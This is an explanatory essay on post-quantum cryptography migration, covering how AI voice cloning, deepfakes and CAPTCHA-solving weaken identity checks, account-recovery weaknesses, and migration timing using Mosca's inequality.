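# What post-quantum cryptography migration teaches about preparing identity systems for AI capability gains

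## Post-quantum migration and the assumptions behind identity systems

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attack by quantum ones. For about a decade, governments and internet companies have been preparing to replace today's public-key cryptography with these algorithms, although nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break the current cryptography. People who run identity systems (the logins, document checks and credentials an organisation uses to decide whom it is dealing with) have a problem that looks similar. Some of their checks work only because AI systems cannot do certain things, or could not when the checks were designed. The PQC migration is a rare case of a whole industry replacing a working security mechanism before anyone can carry out the attack that would defeat it. How much of its method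 applies to an identity system depends on what that system relies on.

### Public-key cryptography in one login

In public-key cryptography, each party has two linked keys, a public key that anyone may see and a private key that stays with its owner. The private key can in principle be worked out from the public one, but this takes more computation than any attacker can manage. A single visit to a bank's website uses such keys for two different purposes.

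The browser and the bank's server first agree on a secret key for encrypting what they send, a step called key establishment. In the classic method, Diffie-Hellman, both sides know a number *g* and a large prime *p*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p* (the remainder after dividing *g^a* by *p*). The server does the same with its own secret number *b*, sending *g^b* mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, mod *p*, and both get *g^(ab)* mod *p*. An eavesdropper who has seen both messages would still need *a* or *b* to compute this result. Recovering either one is the "discrete logarithm" problem, which ordinary computers cannot solve when *p* is this large.

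At this point the browser has a private connection, but the server at the other end could be an impostor. To prove its identity, the server sends a certificate, a short document that ties the bank's web address to a public key, and digitally signs the messages exchanged so far with the matching private key. The browser accepts the certificate because a certificate authority has signed it, and it trusts the authority because of a trust anchor, a public key that came with the browser and that it accepts without further proof. The customer then signs in with a passkey. The bank sends a fresh random challenge, the customer's phone signs it with a private key that works only for this site, and the bank checks the signature using the public key it stored when the customer enrolled.

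Key establishment provides secrecy, and signatures provide authenticity. If an attacker learns to break key establishment in ten years, they can read a conversation recorded today. If they learn to forge signatures in ten years, they can't affect a bank login completed today, but they can impersonate the bank or the customer from then on. Key establishment is also migrating faster than signatures. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reports that 73% of human connections to its network already use post-quantum key establishment, while the certificates on those connections remain classical.

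### What Shor's algorithm does, and what replaces RSA

Most public-key cryptography in use is either RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number *N* into its two primes, or elliptic-curve cryptography, which depends on a version of the discrete logarithm problem. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both. If a number *a* shares no factor with *N*, its powers modulo *N* repeat after some number of steps *r*. *N* divides *a^r* − 1, and if *r* is even, this splits into (*a^(r/2)* − 1)(*a^(r/2)* + 1). Usually each bracket shares a different factor with *N*. With *N* = 15 and *a* = 7, the powers are 7, 4, 13, 1, so *r* is 4 and *a^(r/2)* is 4 modulo 15. The brackets are then 3 and 5, which are the factors of 15. For a number of 600 digits, ordinary computers have no practical way to find *r*. A quantum computer can process a superposition of very many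 exponents together, then apply a transform that makes values unrelated to *r* cancel out, so that a measurement gives strong evidence of *r*. The work grows only polynomially with the length of *N*, so longer RSA keys add little protection. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) puts the effective security of RSA and elliptic curves against such a machine at zero. By contrast, it estimates that the best known quantum attack on AES-128, a cipher in which both sides share one key, cuts its strength from 128 bits to 64, and a longer key restores the lost strength.

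The replacements came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for civilian government and, in practice, for much of the world. In August 2024 NIST (2024) published three:

- FIPS 203 specifies ML-KEM, for key establishment. One party uses the other's public key to wrap a fresh secret, and only the matching private key can unwrap it.
- FIPS 204 specifies ML-DSA, the main algorithm for digital signatures.
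- FIPS 205 specifies SLH-DSA, also for signatures, as a backup in case ML-DSA proves vulnerable.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA depends instead on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that nobody knows how to reverse, so a method for solving those lattice problems would not break it.

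### What the parts of an identity system rely on

A login is only one part of an identity system. NIST also writes the digital identity guidelines for US federal agencies, and its *Digital Identity Model* starts earlier, with identity proofing, which means establishing who a person is before giving them an account or credential. An applicant provides evidence, such as a passport, and details like their name and date of birth. The provider works out which single person the details fit and checks that the evidence is genuine and the details are accurate. It also checks that the applicant is the person the passport describes. If the applicant is at home with a phone, this commonly means comparing a live video of their face with the passport photograph. If the provider reads the passport's chip, it can verify a government's signature on the data, so a forger would have to break the signature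 scheme. The face comparison has no such protection. It is an imitation-based check, which is secure only while faking a face, voice, document or human behaviour is hard or expensive.

Authentication, which checks that someone returning to an account is its rightful holder, should in theory be much safer. NIST requires every authenticator to contain a secret, either a private key or something both sides know, and does not let a fingerprint or face serve as the only factor. An attacker should therefore have to compute or guess a secret. But a password's owner can also hand it over. If a criminal builds a convincing copy of a bank's login page and a customer types the password into it, the criminal gets the password without computing anything, because the assumption that the bank is hard to imitate has failed. A passkey removes this weakness because it will not produce a signature for the wrong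 site. A bank that recognises callers by their voice, however, relies entirely on voices being hard to imitate.

When people lose their phones, account recovery lets them back in without their usual authenticator, and NIST's rules allow several ways of doing it. The strongest in computational terms is a recovery code with at least 64 random bits, which the customer wrote down at enrolment. A code sent by text message or email may have as few as six digits, and is safe only because the provider limits the number of guesses. The customer can also have the code sent to a trusted friend, who then has to be sure who is asking for it. Or the provider can repeat part of the identity proofing, including the face comparison. NIST also allows a conversation with the provider's staff, if a risk analysis supports it. So even if an account is normally protected by a passkey, a convincing imitation of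 the customer's face or voice may be enough to recover it, and an attacker will use that route.

NIST's model defines the subject of an identity system as a person, which leaves out servers, programs and AI agents (AI systems that take actions on someone's behalf). These identify themselves with certificates, with the SSH keys that administrators and programs use to reach servers, or with signed tokens, which are small files stating what the bearer may do. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* covers all three in its advice on finding where an organisation uses cryptography. Machines don't use biometrics such as face recognition, so their credentials depend almost wholly on computation. But a person usually authorised each credential, so it also depends on how that person logged in.

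Each of these mechanisms assumes either that some computation (or some amount of guessing) is infeasible or that imitating a person or an institution is difficult. *Personhood credentials* (2024) makes a similar pair of assumptions. It proposes credentials that show their holder is a real human without revealing which one. The scheme depends on two things AI cannot do: pass as a person in the physical world and forge advanced cryptography.

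Of the two assumptions, the cryptographic one has been examined much more closely. Cryptographers state it exactly so that strangers can attack it and publish how far they got. Hardly anyone writes down how much a convincing fake of a customer's voice is supposed to cost, or for which year the figure holds. The CAPTCHA, the puzzle that asks a web visitor to read distorted letters, is an exception. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, defined it as a cryptographic protocol whose security rests on an unsolved problem in AI. They were explicit that the check would work only until the problem was solved, and they welcomed the prospect that attackers would advance the field by solving it.

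### Three routes by which AI gains defeat an identity system

A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that arrives faster than people can change the systems that depend on AI lacking that ability. This definition is deliberately relative to the affected system, so the same advance in faking video might be a jump for a government that has written remote face checks into law but only a nuisance for a shop that can switch its login method in a week.

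AI-cloned voices and synthetic faces undermine the assumption that people are hard to imitate. Standards have begun to address this, and in July 2025 NIST issued revised guidelines (NIST, 2025) that add controls against forged media and injection attacks, in which a fraudster sends prepared video into the identity check in place of the camera feed.

AI can also find flaws in software, devices and procedures. An attacker can exploit a bug in the login server or a help desk that skips a step even when both assumptions hold. One well-studied flaw is that a chip's power consumption varies slightly with the secret it is handling. Mothukuri and Parizi describe neural networks that used this to recover a 128-bit AES key from a single power measurement of a protected device, without breaking the cipher itself. Older statistical methods needed millions of measurements. Researchers have attacked implementations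 of Kyber, ML-KEM's predecessor, in the same way, so moving to the new standards does not remove this kind of flaw. The remedy is mostly repair, such as patching the server, shielding the chip or retraining staff, and the mechanism can stay in place.

When AI finds a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics, repairing the code does not help, because every correct implementation shares the weakness. Anthropic's model Claude found an unexploited mathematical property in HAWK, a candidate for a further post-quantum signature standard. Combining it with known techniques made the secret key much easier to recover, as Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption* reported. Within the year, this contradicted Mothukuri and Parizi's review, which had concluded that language models fail completely at attacking modern algorithms because of their architecture, and that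 more scale would not fix this. Part of the review's evidence was a test in which 18 models tried to decrypt messages and scored zero on every modern cipher, a narrower task than research into an algorithm's structure. By December 2026, US agencies were warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, though with no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Such discoveries are classical attacks, which run on ordinary computers and do not need a quantum one.

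### The case for moving early, as an argument

The reasoning behind the post-quantum migration has four premises:

1. A foreseeable capability will defeat a mechanism now in use.
2. Replacing that mechanism everywhere takes years.
3. Some of the harm comes before the threat date, the date on which an attacker can first defeat the mechanism in practice.
4. A tested replacement exists.

Therefore replacement should begin before anyone knows the threat date.

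The premises are well supported for quantum computers. Shor's algorithm could break RSA on a large and reliable enough machine, known as a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, but nobody knows when engineers will be able to build one. NIST's FAQ gives estimates ranging from 2030 to more than thirty years away, and still advises preparing now. The second premise also holds. Dustin Moody, who heads the standards project, told administrators in 2024 to start at once because full integration would take time, and a US executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. The third premise describes "harvest now, decrypt later", the recording of encrypted data today in order to read it once the encryption can be broken. The National Security Agency says that adversaries are already doing this. The three post-quantum standards published in 2024 support the fourth premise,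 and NIST (2026) said it remained confident in them after assessing Anthropic's more recent research on lattices.

The argument depends on some of these premises more than others. Without the second, an organisation could follow progress in quantum computing and switch when the danger came close. Without the fourth, an early start might mean spending years installing something worse than what it replaced. The third is not strictly necessary, since a long migration is reason enough to hurry, but it means that even an organisation that finishes the day before the threat date has lost something. The list also leaves out the premise that moving too early does less harm than moving too late. Mothukuri and Parizi address this when they argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who delay migrating, who must justify the belief that their data will stop being sensitive before quantum computers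 arrive.

The reasoning behind replacing RSA applies less neatly to remote face checks. Few people would dispute that AI will defeat these checks, and it may already be able to defeat some of them. The time needed to replace them varies widely, because some require only a new setting in a vendor's software and others require a change in the law. Attackers can collect recordings of faces and voices now, but it is less clear whether these create the same future risk as harvested ciphertext. The hardest premise to carry over is that a replacement exists that is designed to withstand the future attack. Controls that catch this year's forged video are useful, but nobody has tested them against the forgeries of 2030, and face checks have no equivalent of ML-KEM. Often the best available replacement is to verify a signature from a passport chip or a passkey instead of judging appearances. The system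 then no longer assumes that a person is hard to imitate, but it does assume that the signature is hard to break computationally, which Shor's algorithm and now AI threaten.

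## Identity checks that AI imitation weakens

Replacing a face check with a signature is worth the trouble only if the face check is failing, and the evidence of failure varies a good deal among the checks that AI imitation might fool. These checks all work in roughly the same way. Software or a staff member takes a sample, such as a caller's voice, and accepts it if it is close enough to what the rightful person would produce. A stricter threshold means fewer false acceptances, which let impostors in, but more false rejections, which turn the rightful person away. The people who set these thresholds mostly had in mind impostors using their own faces and voices. A threshold that stops those impostors may hardly slow down a deepfake, which is AI-made audio or video that imitates a real person.

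An attacker needs something different for each of the main checks:

| Check | What it measures | What an attacker must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Voice on the phone | How closely a caller sounds like earlier recordings, or like a listener's memory | Speech in the customer's voice, usually live |
| Remote face match with liveness detection | Whether a face matches a document photograph, and whether a living person is at the camera | Video of the right face that can follow instructions |
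| Photographed identity document | Whether layout, print and personal details look genuine | A convincing card or image of one |
| CAPTCHA | Whether a visitor can solve a puzzle and, on some sites, moves the mouse as people do | The answer, with believable movements |
| Video call with a colleague | Whether someone looks, sounds and talks like the colleague | A likeness and a plausible reason for the request |
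| Knowledge questions | Whether a caller knows certain facts about the customer | The facts |

### Voices on the phone

Software that recognises callers by voice converts each recording into a list of numbers describing the speaker, compares it with the list on file, and accepts the caller if the similarity score is above a threshold. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They set the threshold so that only about one ordinary impostor in 10,000 would pass. Then they cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person, which is less than many people have already put online. The clones passed 43%, 56% or 83% of the time, depending on the program. They describe the system as commercial, but it was a research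 model they had trained themselves, so a particular bank's product could do better or worse, though it would have to do far better to hold clones to one in 10,000.

A bank can add a second program that looks for signs of synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues also tested this. They report the detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set to miss synthetic speech as often as it wrongly flags real speech. The rate was 0.8% for clones from the programs that had supplied its training examples, and 24.8% for eight speech generators that were new to it. The second test used only 326 recordings, but it is more realistic because attackers choose their own tools. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, report a more encouraging result. Their detector was right 94.5% of the time across 138 speech systems, only slightly below the 95.5% in a similar 2021 test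 against 13 older systems. It did worst, at about 84%, on speech from systems built like language models, which are now common in open-source software. Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech. The team trained the detector partly on internal data, so others may find the result hard to match.

People are worse than software at detecting deepfake speech. Müller and Choong also ran a public online game in which 1,768 participants heard single clips and labelled each one real or fake. They correctly identified about 71% of the fakes but only 64% of the real recordings. Suppose one in every 1,000 calls to a help desk is a deepfake, and its staff judge calls as accurately as these participants judged clips. They would have a 71% chance of suspecting the fake, but they would also suspect about 360 genuine customers, so almost all of their suspicions would be wrong.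 The participants, who saw the correct answer after each clip, improved a little over their first 20 or so. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, though, brief training changed listeners' brain responses without improving their accuracy. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, average accuracy was below chance.

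Most staff are listening for whether the caller is the customer, not for synthetic speech. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these two judgements on separate groups of about 300 listeners each, using clones of 220 people. The typical listener in the first group judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two different people who sounded alike. Listeners in the second group, who were asked to spot AI, recognised only 61% of the clones.

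*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), which was funded by the company VeryAI, found lower rates among 1,290 listeners who heard the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners matched a clone with its speaker in 59% of responses, and matched two real recordings of the same speaker in 69%. The real recordings came from different interviews, which makes even a genuine match harder to hear. In both studies, listeners accepted clones about five-sixths as often as genuine recordings. The *VIPBench* listeners also heard pairs of different real speakers with the same sex, age bracket and broad accent group, and took them for one person in 26% of responses. A help-desk worker who has never met the customer is in much the same position, so recognising a voice by ear was a weak check even before cloning.

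### Faces, and the video behind the camera

A remote face check matches a selfie to a document photograph and uses liveness detection to try to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. The best independent figures for both steps come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which the US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products at a facility in Maryland.

Matching did well. The department tested 16 products on 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten products met the department's minimum requirements and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Impostors demographically similar to the document's owner raised the rate of false matches 11-fold on the median product,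 and only seven of the 16 kept that rate acceptable. Better matching doesn't help against deepfakes, because even a perfect matcher would accept a perfect copy of the right face, so liveness detection has to stop the copy.

Liveness products varied much more. Passive products analyse the video without asking the user to do anything, while active ones ask for an action. Of 12 passive products, only one kept its acceptance of attacks within the department's limit, at 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Three of the six active products stayed within the limit. The best of them accepted no attacks but turned away about 6% of genuine users. So good liveness detection exists, but a buyer picking a product at random would probably not get it.

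All of these were presentation attacks, in which someone shows a working camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video playing on another phone. An injection attack instead feeds video straight into the identity check. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two forms. In the simpler one, the attacker feeds in a prepared video of the rightful user. In the other, a camera films the impostor and software swaps the face in real time, before the video reaches the check.

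A presentation attack leaves physical traces, such as screen glare, the flatness of paper or the edge of a mask. An injected stream has none of these because it involves no screen, paper or mask. Defenders can still look for flaws in the generated picture, but they also need to verify the video's source, for example by checking that it came from a physical camera on a real phone running an unaltered copy of the app. The international standard for testing liveness products covers only presentation attacks, so a product can pass without being tested against injection.

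In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) built an active liveness system that asked users for a random series of actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face with a hand. They tested it in 108 sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions. In the other 72, they wore someone else's face using one of two public face-swapping programs, whose output was injected in place of the camera feed. The system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

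The actions helped because a face swap tends to break down in unusual poses. When comparing a random attack session with a random genuine one, the detector scored the attack as more suspicious 88% of the time if the user sat still, and 99% of the time if it averaged over all the actions. But covering the face made one of the face-swap programs harder to detect than sitting still did, probably because that program has a feature that keeps hands and other objects in front of the swapped face. Earlier researchers had found the same action effective against older tools, so defenders have to keep testing their list of actions against the tools attackers currently use.

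The trial was small, and the volunteers had no particular reason to get past the system. The 2.8% is also a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 25 attempts would have about a 51% chance of getting in (1 − (1 − 0.028)^25). Real attempts are not independent, since a fake that fails once will often fail again for the same reason, but a provider that allows unlimited retries still loses much of the protection its detector provides.

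### Photographed documents and remembered facts

When an applicant photographs a driving licence, the provider can judge only the card's appearance, because there is no government signature to verify. Document checks did worst in the US Department of Homeland Security's tests. Five of the seven products accepted too many fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The product that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. One product did meet the department's strict goal for stopping fakes. Nearly half the products did no better than chance, according to Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), though Microblink sells document checks and has an interest in making its competitors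 look bad.

A laboratory run by the department's own investigators made the fakes, but Biometric Update does not report how. The results therefore show that the check is weak, but not how much AI has weakened it. AI probably matters here mainly by making forgery easier. A patient forger with a printer could already beat many of these products, and image generation lets people without forgery skills produce fakes in quantity.

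Knowledge questions, such as a mother's maiden name or the amount of a recent payment, fit the definition of an imitation-based check less well, because an attacker needs facts that even a perfect copy of the customer's voice does not supply. They resemble passwords in this respect, except that relatives, former employers and anyone with a leaked database may know the answers. A laboratory error rate would be of little use, because the result depends on which facts have leaked about each customer. AI makes it easier to assemble those facts from many sources. It can also help a caller sound natural when an answer is nearly right, and a member of staff then usually decides by judging the caller's voice.

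### CAPTCHAs and the speed of failure

AI has nearly defeated the CAPTCHA, as the test's inventors foresaw. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) found that the best AI agents still trailed people by 53.3 percentage points. By June 2026, the best of eight models tested in *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) solved 90% of the puzzles on an uncluttered page.

Many sites also record how a visitor reaches the answer, such as the path of the mouse as it drags a puzzle piece and the time it takes. When Song, Su and colleagues added a check of this kind, the best score fell to 45%, and the model that had solved 90% of the puzzles without it solved 24%. A few months later, in October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of up to 80% on nine of the same puzzle types with the behaviour check switched on.

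Solving a CAPTCHA no longer shows that a website's visitor is human. On the 4,000 test puzzles that Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) assembled for *CaptchaArena*, humans scored 94% and three general-purpose commercial models scored between 49% and 69%. A bot that fails a third of the time can still complete an automated sign-up, because it can simply try again. CAPTCHAs do still slow bots down. In the October test, the most successful model took nearly two minutes per puzzle on average, so a bot's operator spends time and money on each one.

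People's ability to recognize fake voices by ear is declining more slowly. Müller and Choong's listeners correctly identified about 71% of fake voices in 2026, compared with about 73% for participants in the same game in 2021, before most current speech systems existed. The 2026 listeners caught only about 65% of the fakes from commercial and language-model systems, the kinds a criminal would most likely use. Accuracy on genuine speech fell more, from 73% to 64%, apparently because people have become more suspicious of everything they hear. For a help desk, the growing problem may be that honest customers can't convince anyone they are real.

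The definition of a capability jump implies that an organisation relying on CAPTCHAs in 2025 had less than a year and a half to replace them. Organisations that rely on staff to recognise voices have had much longer, though that check was weaker than CAPTCHAs from the start.

### What the documented frauds relied on

Colleagues seldom think of a video call as an identity check. Nobody sets a threshold or counts errors, and requests often come from a superior. Firc and colleagues cite a February 2024 CNN report of a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

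In a larger case, US prosecutors charged three people in November 2026 over a scheme that they say used voice and video deepfakes (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). The alleged victims lost about $129 million between 2024 and 2026. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) reports that they include a Missouri hospital system that lost nearly $5 million and a British technology company that lost about $11.5 million. No court has convicted any of the three on these charges, and lawyers for one deny the accusations.

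The indictment shows that much of the scheme was ordinary deception. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an email about a confidential deal that an employee of a New York investment bank received in October 2024, apparently from the chief executive. It came through an electronic signature service with a non-disclosure agreement attached, and it named an outside lawyer to call. Heaton, who writes for a firm that sells technology advice, argues that the fakes did not have to be perfect, because the companies' payment procedures let a convincing voice authorise a transfer, and the supposed lawyer was there to stop anyone from checking. That seems right, since a rule requiring a call back to a known number would have stopped a perfect deepfake as surely as a crude one. But the AI may still have mattered, because an employee who doubted the email could be reassured by what sounded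 like the chief executive's voice.

Official loss figures also suggest that AI imitation is still a small part of fraud. For 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That was about 4% of total reported losses, which SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) put at $20.877 billion. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. In a typical investment scam the victim willingly sends money to someone they have come to trust, so the scammer doesn't have to pass a login or identity check. All other AI-related fraud accounted for about $261 million. Business email compromise, in which criminals write from a hijacked or look-alike email account, cost $3 billion,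 according to ASIS International, and often takes only a stolen mailbox password and a believable invoice.

Losses from AI fraud are certainly higher than reported, because the figure depends on victims mentioning AI in their complaints, and someone fooled by a good clone may never learn that it was one. The size of the undercount is unknown, but even if the real figure were five times the reported one, about four-fifths of the losses would have come from fraud without AI.

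### How account recovery undoes a passkey

AI imitation does not weaken a passkey in normal use. The signature is either valid or not, so the check does not depend on a threshold for how closely someone resembles the customer. Even a perfect copy of the customer's face and voice would not help an attacker compute the signature.

Account recovery is the weak point. Suppose an attacker calls a bank's help desk, claims to be a customer whose phone has been stolen, and asks to register a new one. A customer whose phone really was stolen would make the same call. The staff member asks two or three knowledge questions, listens to the caller's voice, and perhaps sends a link for a remote face check. If the attacker passes, the bank registers a passkey on the attacker's phone. Every later login carries a valid signature, so the bank's systems have no reason to reject it. If the bank also cancels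 the passkey on the phone reported stolen, as it should after a real theft, the rightful customer is locked out.

If the bank's recovery line relied on a voice check like the one Hong and colleagues tested, a cloned voice would have a 43% to 83% chance of getting through, however strong the passkey. Introducing passkeys can also draw more attackers to the recovery line, because stealing passwords no longer works.

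The weak point may also be outside the bank. Many people keep their passkeys in a password manager that copies them between devices, and an attacker who persuades the provider to restore the account may get all of them. Inside a company, an attacker who talks the help desk into resetting an administrator's login can issue new keys and tokens to programs and servers. The attacker then has valid credentials without having broken any cryptography.

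## How long a migration takes and when it must start

An organisation that decides to close a weak recovery route or replace RSA must also decide when to start. That depends on when attackers will be able to exploit the weakness, how long the replacement takes, and how long the protection has to last.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to one line. Let *x* be the shelf life, the number of years for which data or a signature must remain secure. Let *y* be the migration time, the number of years it takes to replace a mechanism everywhere people rely on it. Let *z* be the number of years until the threat date. The protection fails too early if

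*x* + *y* > *z*

The two times are added because an organisation keeps protecting new data with the old cryptography until its migration ends. The last message protected this way, in year *y*, has to stay secret until year *x* + *y*. If the threat date comes before then, an attacker who recorded the message can read it while it still needs to be secret. Rearranging the inequality gives the latest safe start, *z* − *x* − *y* years from now. A negative result means the date has already passed.

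The three cases below use invented numbers to show the arithmetic:

| Case | *x* | *y* | *z* | *x* + *y* | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records sent over the internet | 25 | 8 | 10 | 33 | 23 years ago |
| A live login | about 0 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 years from now |
| A signing root built into a device | 20 | 3 | 10 | 23 | 13 years ago |

The hospital is too late to protect every record. A record it sends today must stay secret until year 25, but an attacker who copies it in transit can read it from year 10. Even if the hospital switched overnight, attackers could already have copies of records from the past 15 years that will still be sensitive in year 10. A faster migration still helps because the new cryptography protects every record sent after the switch. Finishing in four years instead of eight would protect four more years' worth of records.

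The bank has some slack because an attacker gains nothing by forging a login that took place last year. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2024), the draft of NIST's migration plan, makes this point about authentication in general. A system can keep using the old algorithms until a quantum computer can break them, and then its operators must switch them off. A bank that isn't ready by then must either lock out the customers who haven't moved or accept logins that an attacker can forge. Two years is also not much slack, because if the migration takes 12 years instead of eight, the bank should have started two years ago.

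The device relies on signatures with a long shelf life. Its manufacturer builds a public key into a chip, and the device installs any software update that carries a valid signature under that key. The key is a trust anchor, and in some devices nobody can change it after manufacture. If a redesign takes three years, the last devices of the old design will still be in use in year 23, which is 13 years after an attacker can forge an update for them. The attacker doesn't need to have recorded anything beforehand. For equipment like this, Moody and colleagues advise designers to require quantum-resistant signatures from the start. So a login signature can wait, but the key inside a door controller or a card reader may be more urgent than most encrypted traffic.

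### Treating the threat date as a range

Nobody knows *z*, so a more careful version replaces it with a random variable *Z*. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that the threat date arrives within *t* years, the probability that the protection fails too early is

P(*Z* < *x* + *y*) = *F*(*x* + *y*)

NIST cites estimates for quantum computers that range from 2030 to more than thirty years away. If, for illustration, the threat date is equally likely to fall at any time between 4 and 34 years from now, the chance that it falls within *t* years is *F*(*t*) = (*t* − 4)/30 for *t* in that range. The health records would then have a 97% chance of exposure, the device a 63% chance and the login a 13% chance.

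If the bank takes eight years to migrate, there is a 13% chance that attackers will be able to impersonate customers before it finishes. A planner who used only the middle of this range, year 19, would miss that risk. Putting *z* = 19 into the simple inequality, the planner would conclude that the bank had 11 years to spare. With the probabilities, the bank can decide how much risk it will accept and then work out when it must finish. To keep the risk to 5%, it would have to finish in five and a half years.

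The migration time is also uncertain, which can raise the risk even if the average stays the same. Suppose the bank's migration is equally likely to take two years or 14. The average is still eight, but the risk rises from 13% to about 17%. Finishing in year two is no safer than finishing in year four, because in this example the threat cannot arrive before year four, while running on to year 14 adds considerable risk.

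These results are only as reliable as the distribution behind them, and the timing of AI progress is even harder to predict than that of quantum computing. But an organisation can find out its own *x* and *y*, and earlier migrations give it a starting point for estimating *y*.

### How long earlier migrations took

Moody and colleagues estimate that an algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to go from published standard to full use. Much of that time is spent waiting, because most application developers cannot finish their part until others have finished theirs. Standards bodies have to revise the protocols that use the algorithm, programmers have to add it to the software libraries that applications depend on, and certificate authorities have to issue certificates of the new type. Makers of security chips may also need new hardware. Once the applications are ready, customers still have to buy and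 install them. The credit-rating firm Moody's gave a similar estimate of 10 to 15 years for change across all devices, though it expected a few technology companies to protect many users much sooner (Livesay, 2024, *Moody's identifies challenges for implementing post-quantum cryptography standards*).

The retirement of SHA-1 fits these estimates. SHA-1 is a hash function that condenses a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, and for years most digital signatures were made on these fingerprints. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed that an attacker could find two files with the same fingerprint with far less work than the designers intended. A signature on a harmless file would then also be valid for a harmful one. The replacement, SHA-2, had been available since 2001. NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 after 2010, then tolerated it until the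 end of 2013. Certificate authorities did not stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for public websites until the start of 2016. Even then Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, agreed to an exception for a payment company with thousands of card terminals that could not handle SHA-2.

Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, 12 years after the warning. A month later, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The web had finished migrating just in time, but nobody could have planned for so narrow a margin. Other systems are still migrating, and in 2022 NIST gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to remove SHA-1 completely.

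DNSSEC has taken even longer. It adds digital signatures to the directory that turns a web address into the numerical address of a server, so that a visitor's computer can detect a forged entry. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, recalls that the White House budget office gave US agencies until December 2009 to sign their domains. The agencies already had guidance, a pilot to practise on and a separate deadline for submitting their plans. Almost 17 years later, NIST's public scans still find federal domains without signatures. The scans also can't show whether agencies check signatures on their own networks, and a signature protects nobody unless the receiving computer checks it.

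The DNSSEC example probably overstates how slow a migration has to be. No attack forced the agencies to hurry, and we can infer little from a few stragglers in 2026 about when most agencies finished. The SHA-1 migration sped up once browser makers announced dates after which they would reject the old certificates. But in both cases a remainder stayed unmigrated for years after most organisations had moved, and an estimate of *y* has to include it.

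### The deadlines now in force

Since nobody knows *z*, governments have set their own deadlines. The main US order is the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), or Executive Order 14412. It covers "high value assets" and "high impact systems", roughly the civilian systems whose failure or exposure would do the most damage. Agencies must move these systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031.

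The order sets no date for the remaining systems. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the budget office's instructions for carrying out the order, sets a target of 2035, which goes back to a 2022 national security memorandum. Vought also tells agencies to consider the systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030, which amounts to applying Mosca's inequality with a date chosen by officials.

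Other timetables follow a similar pattern:

| Timetable | Applies to | First step | Priority systems | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14412 and the budget office's memo | US civilian agencies | Inventory and planning, 2026–2027 | Key establishment by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | 2035 |
| NIST IR 8547 | Users of NIST's standards | None | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated after 2030 | Disallowed after 2035 |
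| CNSA 2.0 | US national security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027 | Required in general use by end of 2031 | 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | UK organisations | Inventory and plan by 2028 | Most important work by 2031 | 2035 |
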